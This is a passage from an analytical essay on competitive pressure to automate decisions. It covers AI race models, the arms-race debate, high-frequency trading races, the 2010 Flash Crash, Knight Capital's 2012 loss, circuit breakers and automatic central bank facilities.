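Schelling does find a spiral when he adds an imperfect warning system. The less evidence the operator demands before responding, the lower the risk of missing an attack, but the higher the risk of mistaking a seagull for a bomber. When an attack seems more likely, each side will usually demand less evidence. That makes a mistaken attack more likely, which gives the other side a reason to demand less evidence too.

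Suppose each side raises its own risk of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other adds. If a software fault adds one point to A's risk, the two sides' successive responses bring the total increase in A's risk to about 1.33 points. If each side instead adds 0.9 points for every point, the total is about 5.3 points, and if each adds a full point or more, the increase has no limit within the model. These numbers are invented, but they show why the strength of the response can matter more than the original fault. Schelling also allows for a side that lowers its own risk when the other's rises, for example because its enemy has become harder to surprise.

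Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, because each ignores the danger that its false alarms create for the other. A navy that counts only its own losses in H will likewise drop human approval too early, because a mistaken shot at the rival's aircraft may also set off the rival's weapons.

Schelling points out that an agreement to be less trigger-happy is hard to enforce because neither side can see in advance how long the other will wait to be sure. A requirement for human approval is especially hard to enforce. An inspector can count drones, but whether a drone waits for an operator may depend on a software setting that takes a minute to change. Schelling instead suggests measures the other side can observe. A state can visibly reduce its ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay to improve the enemy's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful partners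 who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

His model is about two players and all-out war, so it fits nuclear forces best. A mistaken shot by a naval gun will rarely start a war, which makes the pressure to strike first much weaker.

### Racing to the precipice

Races to develop a system raise the different question of how much caution each competitor gives up before the system exists. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model therefore applies more to testing and approval in advance than to the officer who approves a shot.

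Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values another team's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

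When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little, but when μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by taking more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

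s = μ/(en)

or when s reaches 1, if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and a larger role for skill makes it safer.

The most surprising result concerns how information affects the probability of disaster. The table gives that probability, calculated from the paper's formulas, when no team knows anyone's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when all capabilities are public.

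| | None known | Own known | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team (or complete safety, if the lead is big enough). It therefore takes few precautions when it knows a rival is close behind. A team that knows nothing can't respond this way. Whether public knowledge is less safe than private knowledge depends on the enmity, as the second and third rows show.

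This is a limited argument against disclosure. Publishing how close each competitor is to the goal could make them all less careful. But disclosure rules often concern test results, accidents and precautions, and teams in the model cannot make their safety depend on what others reveal about theirs. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and so of agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. An audit that reports whether a laboratory has done its tests, but not what its newest model can do, would avoid most of the problem.

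The race also hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff. For the first row with nothing known, the formula gives each of the two teams 0.25. If both could commit to full safety, each would get 0.5.

These results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes the whole prize, that the trade-off between safety and speed is fixed, and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Military AI only partly fits these assumptions. The competition doesn't end when the first army delegates strikes to AI, and an unreliable drone may do more harm to the army that flies it than to its enemy. Unreliable weapons also win fewer battles, so improving safety sometimes improves performance too.

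### Which assumptions produce a race

Later models change some of these assumptions. For example, Robert Trager and his co-authors have studied uncertainty about rivals in technology races between states, and the effects of compute prices and safety subsidies on firms. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) or the superintelligence that might follow it.

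*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that states care more about their capability relative to rivals than about absolute safety, and that alignment work slows capability growth. Any state that pauses alone then becomes less secure by its own standard, so all of them cut safety to the lowest workable level. The mathematics is fine, but most of the conclusion is built into the assumptions, because a state that cares mainly about its relative position has little to gain from a mutual pause.

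*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma but disputes how they rank the outcomes. It argues that racing sacrifices some safety, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, even a purely self-interested state might prefer not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, where the costs determine which choice is in their interest. The model includes the size of the leader's advantage, because a leader may be able to pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

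Some experimental evidence supports the last point. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which two companies choose each round between a safe step, which costs money and moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds and the leader gets the prize, but its past unsafe steps may then cause a setback. A company that is two steps behind needs four unsafe rounds to catch a rival that plays safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe step, and that people also responded to their opponent's last move. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that attitudes to risk are only part of the explanation, since the same people behaved differently depending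 on their place in the race.

In that game the setback hits only the winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) similarly assumes that the risk falls only on whoever ignores safety. A private risk gives a competitor its own reasons to be careful, but when the risk is shared, it bears only part of the harm from its carelessness and can't protect itself by being careful alone.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that share the risk and can stop. When disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do, as in the stag hunt. If firms can't reliably tell whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, where each continues in the hope that another will give up first.

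*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms advance capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever capabilities are above the threshold. Firms with equal capabilities pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are further above it, because a pause would take longer. If safety advances by half a unit a year, firms one unit above the threshold must wait two years, while firms five units above it must wait ten. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly can.

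In a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, according to the summary of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result, in which knowledge of rivals was dangerous. The results differ because players in the 2013 model can only adjust their own caution in a single round. When players can stop, watch each other and start again, they can also use the information to check that the other side is keeping the agreement.

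How much a competitor gains by waiting depends on how quickly it learns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the formula 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which people learn to make the system safe and τ is the time they have spent on it. If we read the result as the chance that the system is safe and set λ at 0.5 a year, the first year of work raises that chance from 0 to 39%, while the fifth raises it only from 86% to 92%.

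If a rival may get there first, the best time to launch depends on how likely that is. If losing the race would be as bad as a disaster and the chance of losing is about 10% a year, the best time is after 3.6 years, with a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance of losing is about 40% a year, the best time is after 1.4 years, with a 50% chance of disaster, even though the technology is the same. Somebody who exaggerates the rival's progress will therefore launch too early by his own standards. If losing is much less bad than a disaster, he should wait longer than either figure. *Strategic Preemption* assumes two identical players and a learning rate that they can't change, but it acknowledges that the real race may have more players and that they can invest in safety.

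### The quarrel over the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, objects to the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which limits the term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, at over 10% a year instead of the usual 4 or 5%. An estimate for 2020 put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, roughly 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre adds that AI, like electricity, is a general technology with many uses unrelated to weapons. In a later interview, summarised in Rodriguez, he puts AI at about 1% of the budget and prefers the term "adoption competition", since the advantage goes to whichever organisation learns to use the technology.

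He is right about the total, but a small share of a budget doesn't show how fast the spending is growing. If the share rose from 0.7% to 1%, AI spending grew much faster than the rest of the budget, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Applying Wallace's test more strictly would also mean looking at the rival's spending, and AI spending is hard to measure in any budget.

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* agrees that AI is not an arm and calls the arms race metaphor stale, partly because nobody knows how to measure who is ahead. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, argue that a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better. An article from the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, says that an AI arms race is under way but draws the opposite conclusion from Hegseth's, recommending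 diplomacy to limit its dangers.

Talk of a race can affect behaviour. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argues that the real danger is the perception of a race, which will prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. If officials in A keep saying that B is racing, A becomes less confident that B will hold back, and at some point delegating becomes the sensible choice. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the talk would make no difference because both would delegate anyway.

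Scharre thinks the competition is unsafe even without an arms race. He describes a security dilemma in which each state automates to keep up with the others. He allows that this is an "arms race in speed" in the sense biologists use for predators and prey. Both sides get faster, neither gains an advantage, and people lose control of the fighting.

He also worries that armed forces will skip tests, and cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. This is strong evidence that an armed force will cut testing when it is in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about races, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and not a rival.

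Scharre contrasts the military competition in speed with the one in financial markets. When automated trading made prices unstable, regulators could impose circuit breakers on every firm at once, so no firm lost ground by slowing down. No authority can impose such limits on all armed forces, so states would have to agree to them.

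## What trading data show about races for speed

Financial markets are the easiest place to measure a race for speed. Exchange computers record when each order arrives, and later prices show how much arriving first was worth. Nobody could approve these orders one by one, so the records also show how machines behave when they compete and what people can still do when a machine goes wrong.

### Why competition does not end the race

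*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is the E-mini, a futures contract (an agreement to trade at a fixed price on a later date) that trades in Chicago. The other is SPY, a fund whose shares trade near New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute, but not over a few milliseconds. If the E-mini rises first, a fast trader can buy SPY at its old price, sell the E-mini, and make a nearly riskless profit.

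In 2005 such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7, but the profit on each unit traded had stayed about the same. This trade alone was worth roughly $75 million a year. The opportunity appears whenever one price moves before the other, however fast the firms are, so extra speed only changes who gets the money. Budish and his co-authors therefore call the race socially wasteful. Someone saving for retirement gains nothing when the fund's price is corrected in 7 milliseconds instead of 97.

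Market makers bear much of the cost of these races at first. Suppose one of them offers to sell a share at £10.00 and public news lifts its value to £10.02. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while five equally fast rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so five times out of six a rival comes first and the market maker loses two pence a share. Economists call this latency arbitrage, known to traders as sniping. To cover such losses, market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices for everyone.

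Ordinary trading records don't show these races because they leave out the traders who lost. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to traders whose orders or cancellations came too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

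A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person who takes a fifth of a second to press a button is at least 20,000 times slower than that. In about 4% of races, the runner-up's message reached the exchange before the winner's, and small random delays in the exchange's computers decided the result.

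Races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them, and the average race was worth only about £2 to the winner. In about a fifth of races, the trade was losing money one second later, so the fastest response is fairly often a mistake even when firms are competing on speed.

These small sums cost investors about half a basis point (0.005%), or £50 on a £1 million trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They put the prizes at about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading in London, so it is much less certain than the London results.

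Most of the $5 billion is money that moves from slower traders to faster ones, so it isn't a measure of waste either. The waste is what firms spend to win that money, on microwave links, undersea cables, rooftops next to exchanges, and engineers who could be doing something else. Firms might spend nearly the whole $5 billion, but the exchange's messages don't show how much they do spend.

Automation has been good for investors. Trading costs fell as computers replaced trading floors, although Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall seems to have happened from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second. So letting machines act can bring large gains even if making them ever faster adds very little. But the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that slows down alone will lose its races.

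### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike the small, steady cost of half a basis point, the Flash Crash was sudden. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the account by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary, which gives the following sequence.

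By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, instead of entering orders by hand or using a program that took price and time into account. The whole sale took 20 minutes. When the company had sold partly by hand on an earlier occasion, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

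High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and hold small positions, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund company's program responded to this volume by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

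Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts with each other, buying and selling over 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Unfilled buy orders shrank to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had programmed this pause in advance, so nobody had to decide to use it. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the selling program ran until about 2:51.

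Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move, so that staff could work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades later, and whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some market makers came back with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold they could follow only a few shares.

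With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", unrealistic prices that market makers post only because they are required to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a cent and some at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and that evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, agreed to cancel these trades.

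Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied E-mini records that identify each trading account in *The Flash Crash*. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tend to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves, which forces slower traders to accept a worse price. In calm markets this only makes prices change a few milliseconds sooner, but during the crash it used up the remaining buy orders when very few new ones were coming in.

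People chose the selling program, and people decided to leave the share market, so it is hard to blame the crash on a lack of human decisions. Pausing to think was sensible for each firm, but when many firms paused at once, almost nobody was left to buy. The futures pause probably worked better because it stopped everyone together, so no firm lost ground by waiting. A price limit on the original sale would have been a simple form of advance delegation, and it might have prevented much of the fall without slowing trading.

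### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fault inside one firm is a better test of supervision. Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The regulator's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

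The old software, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when to stop, and never tested the software again. In July 2012 a technician copied new software to seven servers but missed an eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders came in on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending small orders without stopping.

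Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm, lagged when volume was high, and was not connected to the system sending the orders. The technology team looked for the fault while trading went on. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

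In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. If these positions grew steadily, they increased by nearly $150 million a minute, and an automatic stop at $100 million would have ended the incident in about 40 seconds.

Knight's staff had an hour and a half to notice the e-mails, and then 45 minutes in which someone could have disconnected the system. Their main problem was a lack of clear information about the fault and, as the SEC stresses, of guidance on when to disconnect. But even an excellent supervisor who needed two minutes to act would have let about $300 million of unwanted positions build up. The case therefore supports automatic limits but gives little support to having a person approve each order, since thousands of correct-looking orders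 a second would have overwhelmed anyone.

Knight had also had a smaller warning ten months earlier, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks kept using test data after an exercise. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Limits that people set and machines enforce

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and first enforced it against Knight, with a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013). The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a clearly wrong price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

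These checks take a little time, so a firm that wins races by 5 millionths of a second might want to skip them. A rule that applies to every broker removes most of that temptation. Traders resist disclosing their source code much more strongly, and the rule doesn't require them to do so.

A kill switch disconnects a trading system or cancels its outstanding orders. A person or a program can trigger it, for example when more shares leave a system than customers have ordered. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale's lessons for brokers include a control that halts a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior." Since 2018, European rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill function.

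Exchanges apply circuit breakers to all traders. From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 they have instead used price bands, which block trades at prices too far from the recent average. If a share has averaged $40 over five minutes and its band is 5%, nobody can buy or sell it below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. A band would have blocked the one-cent trades of 2010, whereas a pause alone starts only after the price has moved.

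All of these limits are forms of advance delegation. They work even if nobody understands why the software is misbehaving, which would also matter with AI systems. But AI could also cause crises that no single firm's limit would catch.

### Whether halts calm a market

After the Flash Crash, Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* for "deep breath mechanisms" that give markets time to restore order. The best-known evidence for them is the five-second pause in trading during the crash. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such short pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading, so that firms submit their offers together instead of racing to trade first.

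But the pause came when the price had already fallen over 5% for no good reason, and a recovery might have begun anyway. Five seconds would also give people no time to work out what real bad news means. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short in a big news event.

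Longer halts can make investors sell sooner. Suppose trading will stop when an index has fallen 5%, and it has already fallen 4.8%. An investor planning to sell this afternoon may sell now instead, because he might be unable to sell later. If many investors do the same, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. The country's new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market fell 5%, trading paused, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened on 7 January, ending the trading day less than half an hour after it began. The regulator then suspended the rule.

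The American version stops trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again at 13%, and closes the market only at 20%. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index's fall didn't reach 13% on any of them. The wider gap between the limits may explain the difference, since investors had less reason to fear being locked in. The news in March 2020 also may not have justified a 13% fall in one day. A few episodes can't settle whether halts help on average, but they suggest that the choice of limit matters a lot and that a badly chosen one can cause the panic it was meant to stop.

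### Removing the reward for speed

Circuit breakers don't stop the race for speed. Budish and colleagues propose to end it with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand.

The market maker whose £10.00 offer is two pence too low now usually has time to cancel it before the auction. If it fails to, the five rivals who want the share must bid against each other, raising the price to about £10.02, so the market maker loses almost nothing. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than the others gets an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, or about one time in 10,000. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that market makers would then offer to trade larger amounts, which should make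 small flash crashes less likely.

The main real-world test comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in March 2020. According to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*, the exchange had run auctions every five seconds since 2014 and was the only major market to do so throughout regular trading. If the theory is right, the switch should have made trading more expensive.

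In theory, market makers lose more to faster traders under continuous trading and pass the cost on. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) finds the opposite. After a switch from batch auctions to continuous trading, the amount on offer more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading, which is a reason to check the paper's methods but doesn't make it wrong. Academic economists who studied the same switch concluded that it did support the theory.

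The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the Taiwanese index fell 3.7% on the first day of the new system, so a simple comparison of before and after is unreliable. Five seconds is fifty times as long as the interval Budish and his co-authors suggest. A lot of ordinary news can arrive in that time, and investors may dislike the wait, so Taiwan might have gained from abandoning five-second auctions even if auctions ten times a second would have been better still.

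Speed bumps are a smaller change: the exchange delays incoming orders by a fraction of a second. Delaying every message equally doesn't change who arrives first, so a speed bump works only if something can happen during the delay. IEX, an American exchange, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second and uses the time to update the prices of certain resting orders itself. Other exchanges proposed delaying only the orders that take up an offer, so that market makers could cancel first. The objection is that an offer is worth less to investors if its maker can withdraw it after seeing that somebody wants it. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 but rejected the second kind of delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues observe that regulators have no broad consensus on what to do about fast trading.

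### How far the comparison with war goes

The controls inside a single firm carry over to war fairly well. Without its enemy's agreement, an armed force can test old software before reusing it, connect a weapon's limits to its trigger, and tell a crew exactly when to switch the weapon off. Knight's staff watched a number rise without knowing the cause, and the crew of an automatic gun or the operator of a drone swarm could easily do the same.

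Deciding what counts as a safe stop is harder. A broker that disconnects loses some business, while a ship that shuts down its gun during a missile attack may sink. An automatic stop triggered by unusual activity is a particular problem for a defensive weapon, because a real attack would also trigger it. A drone hunting vehicles is more comparable to a broker, since stopping usually just makes it miss a target.

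Scharre points out that armed forces have no common regulator, so the measures an exchange imposes on all traders carry over poorly to war. Even an agreed pause might not calm the fighting, because each side could use the time to reload. In the E-mini market, low prices gave other traders a reason to return and buy, but nothing similar gives an enemy a reason to hold fire. A pause would be most useful when the fighting started by mistake and neither side wanted it.

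Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, though this remedy has limits. On 6 May they cancelled trades 60% below the normal price but let those 50% below stand, and firms told the regulators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade. Nobody can undo a strike, so H, the harm from a wrongful engagement in the break-even formula, is much larger in war. L, the loss from being too slow, is also larger, since losing a race in London costs about £2 and losing one to a missile may mean losing a ship. A navy therefore can't use the market evidence to determine whether H or L should weigh more.

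The trading data are relevant to claims that being faster than a rival is valuable in itself. Two armies that keep shortening their targeting cycles to stay ahead of each other may be like the trading firms in London, which as a group gain nothing when all of them speed up. A ship shooting down a missile is different, because its deadline doesn't depend on how fast any other navy's guns are.

Investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash because regulators could demand records from every participant. After a clash between autonomous weapons, each government would have at best its own records, and it might have to guess whether the other side's first shot resulted from a malfunction or an order.

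## Threats to the financial system and the case for automatic defence

Regulators had months to reconstruct the Flash Crash, but a central bank must respond to a run on a bank or a market while it is happening. Some economists fear that AI-driven trading could make such a crisis too fast for the authorities to handle. Finance ministries and central banks spent much of 2026 on the separate danger that criminals or hostile states will use AI to attack banks and exchanges, whose defences may then have to act without human approval. The cyber threat is much better documented, but evidence for it does not show that AI traders are about to cause a crash.

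### How similar models could speed up a run

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI worsens existing weaknesses in the financial system: heavy borrowing, shortages of cash, and ignorance about who owes what. Even AI that works properly has this effect if it acts quickly, uses the same data as everyone else's AI, and takes into account that selling becomes more attractive when others are about to sell.

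Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten funds hold the same bond, which is worth 100 to each if they all keep it. A fund that sells immediately gets 90. A fund that waits while the others sell gets 60. If a fund thinks the chance that the others will sell is p, it can expect 100 − 40p from waiting, so it should sell once p is above 25%.

Ten human managers who read the same bad news will usually disagree about the chance of a run. Some will put it at 10% and others at 40%, so some will sell while others hold, which leaves time to see what happens. If all ten funds rely on similar models, their estimates may all be 24%, and nobody sells, or all 26%, and everybody does. As in Schelling's model of surprise attack, fear has no effect until it passes a threshold, and then everyone acts at once.

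Similar models could also prevent a run. If the bond is sound and all ten models can tell, a false rumour will not make anyone sell. So AI's effect on the number of crises is uncertain, but its effect on their speed is easier to predict. Danielsson and Uthemann think that a crisis could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. They also see limits to keeping a human in the loop. The example suggests why, because a fund whose committee takes an hour to approve a sale gets 60 if its rivals need a second.

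Runs can be very fast without AI, though. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, mostly because they had read the same messages and could move money from their phones. American regulators closed the bank the next morning and had a weekend to arrange a rescue. They might have less time in an AI-driven run in a market that never closes.

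### Lending that starts by itself

Central banks can stop a run by lending cash against bonds or buying them, but they often decide case by case. In September 2022, British government bonds fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts, and pension funds had to sell more of them to raise cash. The Bank of England stepped in five days after the announcement. That was quick for a bank that had to design a new programme, but it would be too slow in a crisis that lasts an hour.

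Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose facilities that provide cash automatically, on terms the central bank has committed to beforehand. In a later policy brief, they call these "triggered facilities" (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025). They also recommend links through which an authority's AI could communicate directly with private firms' AI.

In the example of the ten funds, suppose the central bank guarantees that a fund that waits will get at least 92. Waiting is then better than selling at 90 whatever the others do, so the run never starts, and the central bank may not have to lend anything. If the central bank instead had to meet to decide whether to help, the funds would still have a reason to sell before the meeting. The case for an automatic facility therefore rests on credibility as well as speed.

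Here the central bank delegates in advance. Its officials still choose the trigger, the price, the acceptable bonds and the maximum amount, but they do so while markets are calm. This arrangement doesn't settle how much the private firms should let their own machines do without human approval.

An automatic facility could go wrong in several ways. If the bond's price has fallen because the borrower is going bankrupt, the central bank pays 92 for something worth 70. Funds that know about the guarantee may borrow more. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that AI helps firms to optimise against existing rules, and a published trigger would make that easier. A firm with many bad bonds could push the price down until the facility opens and then sell the bonds to the central bank.

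A less generous facility reduces these problems and keeps some of the benefit. If the guarantee is 85 instead of 92, a fund should still wait unless it thinks the chance of a run is above 67%. With no guarantee, that threshold is 25%.

Some central bank lending facilities are already partly automatic. Since 2021 the US Federal Reserve has had a standing facility that lends cash overnight against government bonds at a preset rate, so eligible banks and dealers can borrow without waiting for a special decision. The Bank of England opened a facility for pension funds and insurers in 2025 with terms fixed in advance, but officials decide when to activate it. Leaving activation to officials protects the Bank against a false trigger and is probably worth keeping as long as crises take days to develop, but it becomes a liability if they take minutes.

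### What central banks have seen so far

Official assessments treat a crisis caused by AI traders as possible but not yet under way. According to Bruce (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found on 1 April that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that threaten the financial system, but warned that this could change rapidly. In July, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, help with coding, and surveillance. Firms find it hard to predict what these systems will do and to set reliable limits on them in a changing market, and this difficulty has so far kept people in control without regulators having to require it.

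The Bank of England conjectures that firms may rely on AI agents more directly if the agents start to beat older models in tests, and that many agents might then behave alike. To study this, it is working on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* notes that AI agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents show how hard they are to control, individually and in groups. Its summary links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risk.

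In 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned of a market crash. It was concerned about high prices, optimism about AI, and investors who buy shares and bonds with borrowed money (FSB, 2026). People can bid up the shares of AI companies and then sell them off without using AI.

According to the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is concerned about AI agents making payments because AI systems are probabilistic, while payment systems need outcomes to be certain. An agent that gets 99.9% of payments right would still make a thousand wrong ones in every million, and somebody would have to sort out who owes what.

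*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) comes closest to saying that central banks should give up on case-by-case approval. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June that human approval of "all agent actions" is probably unrealistic. Those actions include routine purchases by an agent that refills a customer's fridge, for which the customer can set a weekly limit instead of approving each item. She suggests better rules on accountability, rather than less control of agents, and asks whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models.

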